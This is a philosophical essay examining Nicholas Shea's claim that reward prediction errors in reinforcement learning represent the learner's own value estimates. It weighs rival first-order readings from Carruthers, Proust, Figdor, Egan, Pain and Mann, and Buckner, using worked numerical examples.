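A critic can answer that any particular rat has only one kind of wiring, and that its wiring fully explains what it does. Shea accepts that explanations without content are available and that content sometimes adds little to them. His example is a thermostat with two sensors, one for sunlight and one for warmth, which holds a room slightly steadier than an ordinary thermostat does. He thinks it has representations, even though talk of content hardly improves on a plain causal story about it. So his theory does not require content to be indispensable in every case. But if it adds little in the case of the rat, there is less reason to prefer a content about the estimate to one about the lever. (Shea takes up such first-order readings later in the paper, where he also discusses what Joëlle Proust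 and Peter Carruthers have written about metacognitive feelings.)

### Mismatch, though success depends on inaccuracy

As worded, Shea's claim is only that the value estimate and the feedback don't match. The estimate is about the average payoff and the feedback is about a single payoff, so both can be right even when the numbers differ.

Others have read Shea's thesis more strongly. According to *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, the signal in his account indicates the inaccuracy of the estimate. The blog post says the error represents whether the reward was greater or smaller than expected, then treats this as equivalent to representing whether the expectation was correct.

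The stronger reading has some support, because the explanation of the learner's success depends on the inaccuracy of its estimate. Suppose the rat's estimate for the lever that pays off half the time is 3, which is 2 too low. If the juice comes, the prediction error is +7 and the estimate rises to 4.4. If it doesn't, the prediction error is −3 and the estimate falls to 2.4, which is further from the truth. In both cases the prediction error correctly represents the mismatch and the learner revises the estimate as directed, but the estimate improves only in the first. Learning works because the prediction errors average to the value error, here +2.

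If a signal represents whatever makes its use succeed, it seems the error should represent the estimate as below the *average* reward. Shea's formula would then be too weak, and the error would misrepresent whenever chance affected the reward.

The best reply on Shea's behalf is probably that we need to explain why the whole procedure succeeds, not why each revision does. The procedure works by making a small correction after every mismatch and letting chance differences cancel out. No single error has to be a sign of inaccuracy for this to work, and a learner of this kind can't tell from one payoff how much of the gap is due to luck. This reply seems reasonable, but it makes the signal's content depend on how the learner calculates as well as on what the signal is good for.

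### The thesis in 2018

Shea relies on that dependence in his later book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, where he returns to the thesis in a short passage on what representations can be about. On his theory, a system has representations only if it produces some outcomes in the world outside it, such as getting food. But Shea holds that the system can represent its own sensory inputs, movements or internal states as well as the outside world, if the algorithm it uses to get those outcomes requires it.

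Nicholas Shea considers model-free reinforcement learning a clear example of metarepresentation. This kind of learning estimates values without a model of where actions lead. At one stage, it compares the reward expected for an action with the reward actually received, and the learner uses the difference to update its expectations. Shea thinks this computation requires representing the content of another representation.

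The core thesis is unchanged, and the comparison is still with the reward received, not with the true average. The phrase "actually received" also suggests that "feedback" means the reward itself, but the remark is too brief to settle the point. The passage does not repeat the division into indicative and imperative content, and it cites the earlier paper instead of arguing against first-order readings.

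The book makes it clearer that the thesis depends on which algorithm the system uses. Shea recommends finding out what a system represents by considering which algorithms could produce its behaviour, then looking for evidence of which one it uses. Behaviour alone would not be enough here, because the averaging form of the update rule leads to the same choices without any error signal.

According to the same passage, systems can represent internal states that have no content, such as states of the body. So we still need the argument about explanation to get from the claim that the algorithm compares and updates an internal state to the claim that it represents that state's content.

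### No concept of an estimate, and what follows for animals

Shea treats the contents in question as non-conceptual, so his argument does not require the learner to understand what an estimate is. A person who has the concept can wonder whether her estimate is any good, think about someone else's, or remember one she held last year. The error signal can only mark the estimate just acted on as above or below the feedback. That is enough for a correctness condition, which is all Shea requires.

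This lets the thesis extend to animals that nobody credits with thoughts about thoughts. Shea calls the evidence that dopamine neurons broadcast the signal "as strong a scientific consensus as a philosopher could possibly hope for". However, his model concerns rewards for chosen acts, while the monkeys in the best-known recordings, by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, did not have to do anything to get their juice. Applying the model to the brain therefore also requires assuming that the same kind of signal corrects value estimates for acts.

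Shea attributes the content to a signal inside the rat, so the thesis does not imply that the rat believes its estimate was too low, is aware of having an estimate, or could attribute a mistaken expectation to another rat. He distinguishes this kind of content from that of beliefs, desires and conscious states, which his 2018 theory does not try to explain. At the end of the book he mentions the view that consciously seeing a red rose involves representing oneself as seeing one. He treats this as a possible factor in what conscious states represent, and does not count the prediction error as a case of it.

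## Could the signal be about rewards and actions only?

Shea spends a section of his paper on ways to deflate a metarepresentational reading, that is, to replace it with one on which the signal is only about the world. Part of that section discusses Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers's work on metacognitive feelings, such as feeling unsure of an answer. These feelings seem to be about one's own mind, but Proust and Carruthers have each suggested how they might not be.

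Carruthers looks for something in the world that the feeling could be about instead. In a common experiment, a macaque judges which of two lines is longer. A correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one leads to a dull time-out, but the monkey can also skip to the next trial. Macaques skip more often when the lines are harder to tell apart, and some psychologists conclude that they are aware of their own uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams (2019) reply in *Comparative Metacognition* that a monkey only has to foresee that either answer will probably end in a time-out, which is a judgement about risk. Capuchin monkeys at first made no good use of the skip option, which some took as a sign that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers had suggested that they might be less sensitive to risk, in which case they should skip more when guessing is riskier. When experimenters gave them six answers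 instead of two, so that a guess succeeded less than a fifth of the time, the capuchins began to skip as well.

Proust doesn't treat metacognitive feelings as reports. She has compared them to traffic lights, which stop or redirect cars without describing anything. Proust (2019) suggests that people hold the opposite view partly because of the word "metacognition", whose Greek prefix invites a second-order reading.

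Someone could apply either approach to the prediction error. On the first, the error would have to represent a fact about levers and juice, and on the second, an instruction about pressing levers. Carruthers and Williams give a general reason to try, pointing out that one process can control another, or monitor its output, without representing it. Attention controls perception, for example, but nobody thinks this makes attention a representation of perception. So the fact that the error changes an estimate is not enough to make it about the estimate.

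This objection doesn't depend on whether animals have concepts, since Carruthers and Williams accept that a non-conceptual representation of one's own cognitive processes would count as metacognition, just as a non-conceptual perception of a colour still represents the colour. In later work Carruthers has criticised some of Shea's suggestions about metacognition, but he defends other cases of the same general kind, none of which is a reward prediction error. He thinks that a creature deciding whether a task is worth the mental effort may represent how hard its own mind is working, without having any theory of minds. With Williams, he has argued similarly about curiosity and the signals involved in unsuccessful memory searches.

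### Above or below the real average

Perhaps the error represents the juice as more or less than the lever gives on average, which would be a fact about the lever alone. This reading fits a well-trained rat, because an accurate estimate equals the average, so subtracting either one from the juice received gives the same error.

The problem appears while the rat is still learning. Suppose a lever gives four or six drops with equal chance, so its real average is 5, but the rat estimates 8. The rat presses and gets six drops. That is 1 above the average, but the error is 6 − 8 = −2. With a learning rate of 0.5, this error lowers the estimate to 7, closer to the real average, whereas an error of +1 would have raised it to 8.5. The table also shows the four-drop case.

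| Payoff | Error (payoff − estimate) | Estimate after | Payoff − real average | Estimate after, if that were the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 6 | −1 | 7.5 |
| 6 | −2 | 7 | +1 | 8.5 |

On average, the rat's next estimate is 6.5, so one press removes half of the gap. If the error measured how far the payoff was from the real average, the estimate would stay at 8 on average however long the rat went on, because payoffs fall below their own average as much as they rise above it. After 100 presses, individual estimates would typically be about 5 above or below 8.

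A defender could reply that signals can be wrong, and that the error misrepresents the payoff until the rat has got to know the lever. But on this reading, the mistake is what corrects the estimate. While the estimate is 8, every error is 3 lower than it should be, which is exactly how much too high the estimate is. If the errors became accurate by this standard, the rat would stop learning. The real average is therefore a poor candidate for what the signal represents, since the signal is there to help the rat learn.

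A more careful version replaces the lever's real average payoff with its recent payoffs. The estimate is a weighted average of past payoffs, plus a remnant of its starting value. With a learning rate of 0.5, the latest payoff has a weight of a half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. After many presses, the error is therefore almost exactly the new payoff minus a weighted average of the earlier ones. It could represent the juice as less than the lever has been giving lately, which concerns the lever's history and not any estimate.

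The record and the estimate differ when something other than juice changes the estimate. Suppose the lever's weighted record is 5, and a disturbance in the rat's brain raises the estimate from 5 to 8. If the rat then gets six drops, that is 1 more than the record but 2 less than the estimate. The error is therefore −2, which starts to undo the disturbance's effect. A rat may also have an estimate for a lever it has never pressed, as in the earlier example where both estimates began at 2. Its first press produces an error even though the lever has no record.

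### Better or worse than the alternatives

The error might represent how one lever compares with the other, rather than how the juice compares with what the same lever usually gives. A signal that represented an animal's latest action as better or worse than its other options would help the animal choose.

In Shea's model, the error doesn't show which action is better. Suppose the left lever always gives 8 drops and the right lever always gives 2, and the rat's estimates are 10 and 1. Pressing left produces an error of −2 and pressing right an error of +1, even though left is the better lever. Once the estimates reach 8 and 2, every press produces an error of zero, although left still gives 6 more drops.

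The reading does better in the actor-critic arrangement, where the critic has a single estimate for the state rather than one for each action. In the earlier example, going left brought 5 and going right brought 1, so a true estimate of 3 gave errors of +2 and −2. These equal the actions' advantages, which is what a comparison of the two actions should give. But if the estimate is 8, the errors are −3 and −7, and going left produces a negative error although it is still the better choice. The information about which action is better is in the difference between the two errors, not in either error alone.

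The critic is also a problem for the view that the signal is only about rewards and actions. Even when its estimate is a correct 3, the critic raises that estimate each time the agent goes left. That left is better than right is no reason to raise the estimate, since the value of the state already takes both actions into account. Shea's claim would still stand for the critic if the signal had a different content for each consumer, comparing actions for the actor and correcting an estimate for the critic.

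Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman propose that dopamine signals errors about more than reward, in which case a comparison of actions would also be too narrow an account of the signal. Their theory is partly meant to explain identity unblocking, in which an animal learns from a change in the kind of reward even though the reward's value stays the same. Such a surprise doesn't make any action better or worse than the others.

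### Two drops below eight

The example with an estimate of 8 and a payoff of 6 allows a different first-order reading. The error of −2 may represent the juice as two drops less than *eight drops*. Eight happens to be the amount the rat's estimate represents, but on this reading the error is about the amount, not the estimate. The error is then correct, and it produces the right change.

Carruthers and Williams make a point about attention, not prediction errors, that lends some support to this view. The brain checks percepts and memories outside the focus of attention for anything relevant, and they argue that this process is about the things represented, not the percepts or memories themselves. If the same is true of the lever, the learner compares the juice it gets to eight drops, and the estimate only makes that amount available for comparison.

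A shopper with £6 who sees a price tag of £8 can have either kind of thought. She can think "I have £2 less than £8" or "I have £2 less than the price on the tag". Both are true, but if the tag had shown £7, only the first would have been true. We can't tell from the rat's behaviour which kind of thought its error resembles, because if the estimate had been 7, the error would have been −1 rather than −2.

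Interventions do not distinguish the two readings either. If an experimenter changes the juice, both readings predict the same new error. If she changes the stored estimate, the amount in the comparison changes with it. If a glitch turns an error of −2 into +3, the error is wrong on both readings. The earlier example of two rats with opposite wiring gave a reason to think that the error concerns how much juice the estimate represents, not how fast certain neurons fire. But that example fits the amount reading too, which also depends on how much juice the estimate represents.

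The two readings can differ on whether an error is correct if the learner makes a faulty copy of the estimate. Suppose the stored estimate is 8, but the subtraction uses 7. Six drops come, so the error is −1. This is wrong if the error is about the stored estimate, which is 2 above the payoff, but right if it is about the amount used in the subtraction. The first verdict is more helpful because it explains why the estimate falls only to 7.5 instead of 7. But a defender of the amount reading could say that the relevant amount is the stored 8, which would make the error wrong on both readings. The rat behaves the same way whichever verdict is right.

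As noted earlier, correlation does not settle what a state represents, and this limits what brain recordings can show. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, apply this point to metarepresentation, using the example of a visual state that represents a moving red object. The brain builds this state from earlier ones, including a state that represents only the motion. The final state should correlate with the motion state at least as reliably as with moving red objects, since both states occur when the brain wrongly registers a red object as moving. In the case of the lever, the estimate and the amount match perfectly, because the amount is by definition whatever the estimate represents. More recordings would therefore not show which of the two the signal represents.

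Unlike the earlier device with two thermometers, the learner changes one of the two things it compares, which favours the metarepresentational reading. The rat has already drunk the juice, and the learner changes its stored estimate of eight drops. The difference between six drops and eight is a reason to change that estimate only because the rat expected eight.

Still, a signal doesn't have to represent everything that makes it useful. A smoke alarm is useful only if someone can hear it, but it represents smoke, not people. A defender of the amount reading could say that the wiring ensures that the rat compares the juice with what it expected, so the error doesn't also have to represent that the rat had an expectation. Shea's reading relies on the wiring in a similar way, since the number −2 doesn't specify which lever's estimate is too high.

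This first-order reading is the hardest to rule out, and no example in which the learner does something unexpected can do so. But it covers only the indicative half of Shea's account. The other half is an instruction to lower the estimate, and that instruction seems to be about the estimate even if the comparison isn't. A fully first-order account would also have to replace the instruction.

### A pure instruction

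Proust's comparison with traffic lights suggests that the error might have no indicative content and only direct the learner to strengthen or weaken a disposition. An error of −2 would direct the rat to press the lever less, and an error of +2 to press it more. The instruction has to be about behaviour, because an instruction to revise what an estimate represents would still pass Shea's test.

This reading suits the actor, whose preferences are only tendencies to act and do not represent amounts of reward. It suits some simpler learners even better, such as one that has no value estimates and just strengthens each action in proportion to the reward that follows. Describing that learner in terms of instructions seems to leave nothing out.

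In Shea's model, though, it is not obvious what the instruction would be. Suppose the estimate for the left lever falls from 8 to 7, as in the example. If the estimate for the right lever is 2, the rat's share of left presses falls from 80% to about 78%. If the estimate for the right lever is 8, the share falls from 50% to about 47%. The same error therefore changes how often the rat presses left by different amounts, but it lowers the estimate for the left lever by 1 in both cases.

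A defender could restate the instruction in terms of the lever's *weight* in the choice. The rat chooses levers in proportion to its stored numbers, so each number is a weight. An error of −2 lowers the lever's weight by 1, regardless of the other lever's weight. But the weight and the estimate are the same number in this model, so lowering one always lowers the other.

But the way the weight changes makes more sense if it is an estimate. When six drops of juice come, a weight of 8 goes down and a weight of 4 goes up, so over time the weight settles near the average number of drops the lever gives. We would expect this of an estimate of juice. A tendency to press the lever wouldn't need to match the amount of juice, because a rat could favour the better lever with weights on any scale.

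The number can also have uses unrelated to choosing. In the example with the tone and the light, the estimate for the light is part of the target for the tone, so raising it changes what the animal learns to expect when it hears the tone. This happens even if the animal has nothing to do, as in Schultz's recordings, where the monkeys only had to wait for their juice. A defender could look for some other disposition that the signal strengthens, such as licking in advance, but the estimate for the light would still affect learning about the tone by representing an amount of reward.

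It is harder to settle whether the signal also has indicative content. If a passenger with a map shouts "Left!", the order is a good one because the road goes left, but that doesn't mean the passenger has described the road. Similarly, the error might correlate with a mismatch and direct a revision without representing the mismatch. On Shea's theory, the error has indicative content because its connection with the mismatch helps to explain why the revisions work. Someone who doesn't accept that theory could ask whether another mechanism uses the same error for a purpose other than changing an estimate or a preference. If one did, it would be less plausible that the error was only an instruction to change them.

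### An evaluation of the estimate

Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, rejects both halves of Shea's account without replacing them with contents about rewards and actions. She argues that prediction errors are evaluations, and that evaluations are not representations. She is writing about predictive coding, in which the brain passes on only the part of its sensory input that it failed to predict. On her view, the content of an error is roughly that there is a discrepancy of a certain size and direction. The system can respond by changing its predictions or its behaviour.

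Figdor objects to the imperative half because the system doesn't have to revise anything in response to an error. It may not pass on a small error, and it may give little weight to one it treats as unreliable. She finds it unclear what an optional instruction would be. If she is right, the objection also counts against the view that the error is a pure instruction. But it has less force for Shea's learner, which always revises its estimate by a fraction of the error. Figdor and Shea are also discussing different signals. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* points out that Shea's claim is about signals scientists have found in the brain, whereas the errors in a predictive hierarchy are still hypothetical.

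Her main objection to the indicative half is that classing representations as true or false is too crude for prediction errors. An estimate that is nearly right and one that is wildly wrong would both count as false, although the system should respond to them very differently. This seems unfair to Shea, since the content he proposes includes the size of the difference. An error signal of −2 and one of −6 have different correctness conditions, and each can be exactly right.

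Figdor also points out that a predictive coding system sends no error when its prediction is correct. If the error were a representation of the prediction, she argues, it could represent predictions as incorrect but never as correct. Dopamine neurons may not have this problem. Shea describes them as firing at a background rate, which rises briefly when an unpredicted reward comes and falls when a predicted one doesn't. Firing that stays at the background rate could therefore represent a difference of zero.

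Figdor also worries that errors could be accurate or inaccurate only if there were discrepancies for them to match, and does not want to count discrepancies among the things that exist. But a difference of two drops between an estimate and a payoff doesn't seem to be an extra object, any more than a difference of two centimetres between two people's heights is.

Figdor's alternative gives little support to the view that the error is only about levers and juice, because she describes errors as evaluations of the system's predictions. She also thinks these evaluations can be wrong. If the estimate is 8 drops and the rat receives 6, she calls an error of −2 a "Goldilocks" signal. An error of −1 would be optimistic because it understates the difference, and an error of −3 would be pessimistic because it exaggerates it. The error of −2 gets the difference right only because the estimate represents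 two drops more than the rat received. Figdor would deny that getting a difference right is a kind of truth, but Shea's test requires only a correctness condition that concerns the content of another representation, and Figdor's account of misevaluation appears to provide one.

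## Does the answer depend on the theory of content?

Figdor and Shea agree that a good error signal matches the difference between what the learner expected and what it got. They disagree about whether matching that difference is a way of representing it. Further facts about the learner's actions or rewards won't settle this, because it depends on what gives an internal state its content. Philosophers have several theories of content, and these don't all have the same implications for the prediction error.

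### Senders, receivers and functions

Ruth Millikan's theory, a form of teleosemantics, explains content in terms of biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its proper function, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Learning can also establish functions. In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Ross Pain and Stephen Francis Mann give the example of a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Its disposition to press has the function of getting the lever pressed, because earlier presses were followed by food, which made later presses more likely.

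On this theory, a representation is a signal between a sender and a receiver. The receiver has the function of producing some effect, but its success depends on a state of affairs that it can't respond to directly. The sender has the function of helping, and it produces a signal that the receiver can respond to. If the receiver does better because the signal correlates with the state of affairs, the signal describes that state of affairs and directs the receiver to produce the effect.

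In Shea's learner, the sender is whatever subtracts the estimate from the feedback, and the receiver is whatever updates the estimate. The receiver's function is to bring the estimate close to the average amount of juice the lever delivers. It has no access to the juice signal, so it depends on the error to move the estimate by the right amount. When the estimate is 2 and eight drops come, the error of +6 represents the estimate as too low and directs the receiver to raise it. Millikan's theory supports Shea's conclusion fairly easily, because it requires only that the receiver lack access to the represented state of affairs, which can be inside the animal's head.

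It gives less support to his wording, because the estimate's inaccuracy matters to the receiver, not its difference from one payoff. If prediction errors represent inaccuracy, many of them are false. That is consistent with teleosemantics, since a signal may be wrong very often and still exist because of the occasions when it was right.

Not everyone thinks such a simple go-between is a representation. *Predictive processing and the representation wars* argues that prediction and error signals concern only proximal conditions, meaning those close to them in the causal chain, so we can explain how the signals work without mentioning representation. It adds that teleosemantics can't show that they are representations, because the theory assumes that something is a representation and explains only what it represents. This doesn't seem true of Pain and Mann's version, in which a signal is a representation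 because it has the right sender, receiver and functions. The point about proximity is harder to dismiss. If a single mechanism received the juice signal and adjusted the estimate, as in the averaging form of the update rule, there would be no go-between and so nothing to represent the estimate as too low. It may seem odd that dividing this work between two neighbouring mechanisms could create a metarepresentation.

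### Extending the thesis to predictive processing

Pain and Mann are mainly interested in predictive processing, the theory that the brain contains a hierarchy of models of the world. Lower models predict small, fast changes, such as which receptors in the eye will respond next, while higher models predict broader, slower ones, such as how a friend's temperament will change after the birth of a child. Each model sends predictions to the one below it, receives errors back, adjusts to reduce them, and passes any remaining errors up.

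For a prediction, the higher model is the sender and the lower model is the receiver. The prediction describes the input that the lower model is about to get and directs that model to adjust its expectations. The higher model may have more information than the lower one, even though the lower one is closer to the world. Pain and Mann compare the higher model to an analyst who never leaves the house but gets letters from many forgetful servants, and who may eventually know more than any one of them.

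When an error travels up, the lower model is the sender and the higher one is the receiver. The error describes how far the higher model's earlier prediction differed from the input the lower model received. It directs the higher model either to revise its expectations or to change something in the world, since either should prevent similar errors in future.

Pain and Mann conclude that these errors are metarepresentations, for much the same reason as Shea. When an error gets the size of the difference right, the higher model's revisions lead to better predictions. Pain and Mann see Shea's learner as a very simple case of the same thing. It tracks one feature of the world, the expected reward, and makes one kind of prediction, whereas a model in the hierarchy tracks many features and predicts many kinds of input.

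But they don't think the error is about the model. Shea's learner stores an estimate, and that estimate is also its prediction. In the hierarchy, predictions are generated from a model that stores information about causes and probabilities, and the brain compares the prediction, not the model, with the input. A bad prediction could come from any of several faults in the model, so an error that measures how far off the prediction was doesn't specify what is wrong with the model.

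This distinction is reasonable, but it removes one of the best reasons for accepting Shea's conclusion. Shea's learner changes the estimate, whereas in the hierarchy the prediction is already past and what changes is the model or the world. An error can still describe one thing and direct a change in another, as when a cook hears that last night's soup was too salty and changes the recipe. But Pain and Mann can't cite a change in the prediction as evidence that the error is about it. They have to rely on the claim that the prediction's inaccuracy explains why revising the model helps.

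Pain and Mann also give an example that suggests a different answer. Someone wakes in the dark and mistakes a pile of clothes on a chair for a sinister figure. Pain and Mann write that both the predictions and the errors then have the content that there is a sinister figure, and that they direct the person to turn on the light. That content is about what is in the corner of the room, not about a prediction. The difficulty may come from teleosemantics itself, because a theorist can apply it either to the higher model's revision, whose success depends on how far off the prediction was, or to how the person copes with the situation, which depends on what is on the chair.

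Pain and Mann also consider the objection that a first-order representation must already have content for the error to be about it, yet the error seems to be what makes that representation accurate. They reply that getting content is different from staying accurate. On their view, a model has content because its structure resembles the causal structure of the world, and innate structure could provide a rough resemblance before any errors occur.

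The objection applies to Shea's learner too, but this reply is weaker there because a single number has hardly any structure. A better reply is that the estimate has content because it correlates with the lever's average reward and guides the rat's choices. The correlation exists because past errors moved the estimate up and down. They could do this by their size alone, so the estimate's content doesn't depend on what the errors represented.

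The whole extension depends on the brain's containing such hierarchies, which Pain and Mann don't regard as settled.

### Correlations that explain success

Shea's 2018 theory also ties content to success, but to the whole system's success rather than a single receiver's. It starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised. For the rat, getting juice is a task function. In a machine, a designer's intention can take the place of this history of stabilisation. A component represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system's algorithm performs its task functions.

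Some representations get their content from structural correspondence instead, as a map does when distances on paper match distances on the ground. The prediction error, by contrast, just goes up and down with a quantity. In a reply to the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, Shea treats such signals as a matter of correlation.

In this theory, the word "unmediated" determines which of several explanatory correlations fixes the content. Certain cells in a frog's eye fire when a fly goes past, which makes the frog dart out its tongue. Their firing correlates with both little black things and nutritious flying objects. The correlation with black things helps to explain how frogs get fed only because most little black things nearby are nutritious. The correlation with nutritious objects helps to explain it without that further fact, so Shea takes it to fix the content.

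In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) objects that the two correlations are equally real and that the frog exploits both. She thinks Shea prefers one because it makes for a simpler explanation, and that what theorists find simple can't determine what a frog's cells represent. Shea replies that he is choosing between causes, not between explanations. The frog survives because its food is nutritious, not because the food is black. Similarly, an object's mass tips the scales, not its size, even if bigger objects are usually heavier.

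This dispute bears on the first-order reading that was hardest to rule out, on which an error of −2 represents six drops as two fewer than *eight drops*. The fact that the rat got two drops fewer than eight explains why it should lower its estimate only if we add that it expected eight, whereas the fact that it got two drops fewer than the estimate represents explains this without any addition. An error of −2 also doesn't correlate with any particular amount of juice, since it occurs when the rat expects three drops and gets one as well. These cases share a relation between the juice and the estimate. Shea's theory therefore favours his metarepresentational reading, provided that his distinction is as objective as he says. A defender of the amount reading can reply that the amount in question changes with the context, and that we prefer the other description only because it covers every case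 at once. This reply is very close to Egan's objection about the frog.

The theory is less clear about whether the error represents a mismatch or an inaccuracy. The frog example suggests inaccuracy, since a mismatch with one payoff helps explain successful learning only if mismatches tend to go with inaccurate estimates. But for states in the middle of a computation, Shea also requires that the conditions they represent "march in step" with the computation. For example, if the brain works out an object's direction from signals about colour and local motion, facts about colour and local motion must together make that direction more likely.

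This requirement seems to favour a first-order reading if we apply it only to the subtraction. The feedback correlates with the juice and the estimate with the lever's average, so the result ought to represent how far the juice was above or below that average. The requirement is harder to apply to the next step, where the error raises the estimate from 2 to 3.2. The lever itself stays the same, and only the amount of juice the rat represents it as giving changes. A critic could answer that learning is a kind of inference, and inferences don't have to mirror changes in the things they are about. But the error still has to be the right size to correct the estimate. When the rat first presses a lever that always gives eight drops, the estimate has to rise even though the juice equals the lever's average.

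Perhaps the error's content is only that the estimate is *probably* too low. In reply to the philosopher Steven Gross, Shea allows that signals can represent probabilities. Suppose that, while the system was taking shape, estimates were typically off by 2 drops and payoffs typically varied by 4 drops around their average (both standard deviations of normal distributions). Given an error of +6, the estimate would then be 1.2 drops too low on average, because 6 × 2² / (2² + 4²) = 1.2. A learner with a learning rate (α) of 0.2 raises its estimate by exactly that much. If payoffs later varied by only 2 drops, the same error would mean that the estimate was 3 drops too low on average, and the learner would correct it too slowly. This fits Shea's suggestion that probabilistic contents should explain how badly things go when the probabilities change. But the assumption about how much payoffs vary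 seems to be part of the learning rate, not the error, so it isn't clear that the error itself represents a probability.

#### Doubts about the foundations

The neuroscientist John Krakauer raises a more basic objection. He argues that a system has representations only if it has something like an internal model that it can use away from the situation at hand. Shea's learner has no such model, so if Krakauer is right, its estimate has no content and there is nothing for the error to be about. Shea answers that we discover representations instead of positing them whenever behaviour seems to require them. Similarly, natural selection is at work when dark moths outnumber light ones in a dark forest, even though we can explain the difference just by mentioning predators. Shea can therefore maintain that simple learners have representations, even where content adds little to the explanation of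 what they do.

In a 2021 review of Shea's book, the philosopher Robert Rupert doubts that cognitive science is about success. He thinks it tries to explain unusual patterns of behaviour, including addiction, whether or not they count as successes. Suppose a drug adds 3 to every error a rat computes. If a lever always gives five drops of juice, the rat's estimate will settle at 8, where the error is zero. On Shea's theory, the zero misrepresents the estimate as matching the juice, and this explains why the rat keeps overvaluing the lever. Rupert could accept that explanation without calling the rat's behaviour a failure. He thinks much of Shea's framework could survive without the emphasis on success, so his objection doesn't by itself favour a first-order reading.

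### Content as a gloss

Egan's own view is more radical. Matthen explains in *Representationalism Defended* that Egan distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. The mathematical content of a state is its role in the function that a mechanism computes. In the rat, one state stands for 8, another for 2, and a third for their difference, 6. Cognitive content concerns things like levers and juice. Egan regards it as a gloss that helps scientists describe a mechanism but isn't an essential part of their theory.

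The mathematical content of the error isn't about the estimate, because 6 is the same number whether it comes from 8 − 2 or from 6 − 0. "The estimate was too low" and "there was more juice than usual" are both glosses. A scientist studying how estimates change may prefer the first, and one studying choice may prefer the second. On Egan's view, there is no further fact about which of them the signal really represents.

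Egan can also explain the two rats whose neurons encode the same estimates in opposite ways. Both rats subtract one number from another and add a fifth of the result to the estimate, so a mathematical rule covers both rats just as well as a rule about what their estimates represent does. To explain why this calculation gets them juice, Egan would add that the numbers correlate with amounts of juice, without calling the correlation representation.

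Shea replies that correlations can't explain why some outcomes count as successes. This seems to be a better reason for assigning content to the estimate than to the error. To explain why the rat does well, we have to connect its estimates with juice somehow. Once we have, the subtraction and the update rule appear to explain the rest, whether or not we add that the error is about the estimate.

Egan combines this view of content with realism about vehicles. She thinks the internal structures are real and is willing to call them representations. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these two positions "uneasy bedfellows". Together they imply that a burst of dopamine firing is a real representational vehicle, although nothing in the brain determines what it represents. Heemskerk, in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content and says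 that the gloss, as Egan conceives of it, is a way of marketing one's research.

### Theories that start from error

Some philosophers give errors a much larger role. They hold that a system represents the world partly because it can detect that it has got the world wrong. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) mentions Mark Bickhard's 1993 work as a precursor. He also mentions Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski, who argue that mechanisms for anticipating and correcting errors give representations a distinctive causal role.

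Buckner developed his theory in response to a problem with theories that base a state's content on the animal's past. If a state represents whatever it correlated with perfectly during learning, the animal can't have made mistakes while it was learning. But if an imperfect correlation is enough, there are too many candidates for what the state represents. Buckner looks to the future instead, and holds that a state represents whatever it tends to track better over time as the system responds to prediction errors. This works well for value estimates. A rat's estimate for a lever that always gives eight drops may start at two, but corrections bring it closer to eight, so it represents the lever's average payoff even while it is wrong.

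Buckner's theory concerns what whole agents represent, so he isn't committed to any view about the error signal. His definition can still be applied to the signal, and it then favours a first-order reading, specifically the one that does worst at explaining how the rat learns. The error matches the difference between the juice and the estimate perfectly from the first press, so learning can't improve that match. But learning does improve the match between the error and how the juice compares with the lever's real average. On the first press the error is +6, although the juice is exactly average, and after many presses the error is close to zero.

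It is probably better to say that the definition applies only to states the system corrects. In this learner, no mechanism checks the error signal. If a glitch produces an error of +3, later errors will gradually undo its effect on the estimate, but nothing detects that the +3 was wrong. If we apply the theory this way, the estimate is a representation, and the error helps make it one but has no content of its own by the same standard.

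These philosophers also have a reason to avoid Shea's conclusion, or at least to leave it out of their theories. If the estimate had content only because the prediction error represented it as wrong, the error would have to be about content that didn't yet exist. They can avoid this circularity by describing error detection as a physical process of comparing and adjusting.

### One error with two consumers

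In the actor-critic arrangement, the error has two consumers, the critic and the actor. Raising the critic's estimate is an improvement if the estimate was too low, whereas raising the actor's preference for an action is an improvement if the action was better than what the agent gets on average. In the earlier example, the agent goes left for 5 or right for 1 equally often, so the state's true value is 3. If the critic's estimate is already 3, going left meets the second condition but not the first.

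| Estimate | Action | Payoff | Error | The estimate was | The action was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Left | 5 | +2 | Correct | 2 better than average |
| 3 | Right | 1 | −2 | Correct | 2 worse than average |
| 0 | Right | 1 | +1 | 3 too low | 2 worse than average |
| 8 | Left | 5 | −3 | 5 too high | 2 better than average |

When the estimate is correct, only the actor has anything to learn. When the estimate is 0 or 8, the error in these rows has the right sign for training the critic but the wrong sign for training the actor.

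Millikan's theory naturally suggests that the error has two contents, because it has two receivers with different functions. The error of +1 correctly represents to the critic that its estimate was too low, and wrongly represents to the actor that going right was better than average. A signal can have two contents without contradiction, just as a whistle can mean one thing to a sheepdog and another to a football team. But then only the content for the critic makes the error a metarepresentation.

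Someone who wants a single content could choose the mismatch, since the error equals the difference between the payoff and the estimate in every row. Shea's theory gives this choice some support, because it considers content in light of how the whole algorithm gets the agent its rewards. In his reply to Egan, Shea says that using an early signal for several purposes favours a more modest content, such as "little black thing" instead of "fly". By the same reasoning, having two consumers should favour "the payoff was 2 above the estimate" over either "the estimate was 2 too low" or "the action was 2 better than average". The signal would then have one indicative content and two imperative ones, to raise the estimate and to raise the preference.

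This supports the wording of Shea's original thesis better than his single-consumer model did. However, the actor uses the estimate only as a baseline and doesn't change it, so the actor's role is no reason to prefer the content "2 above the estimate" to "2 above three". The case for saying that the content is about the estimate still rests entirely on the critic.

The actor's instruction might pass Shea's test in a different way. Shea told Krakauer that learning a policy directly, without a model, can also involve computing with representations. If the preference for going left is a representation with imperative content, then an instruction to strengthen it concerns a representation, though it is less clear whether it concerns that representation's *content*. The instruction passes the test if the content is "go left with this much weight", but it fails if the weight is only the influence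 that "go left" has on the agent's choice, because the instruction is then about how a vehicle operates.

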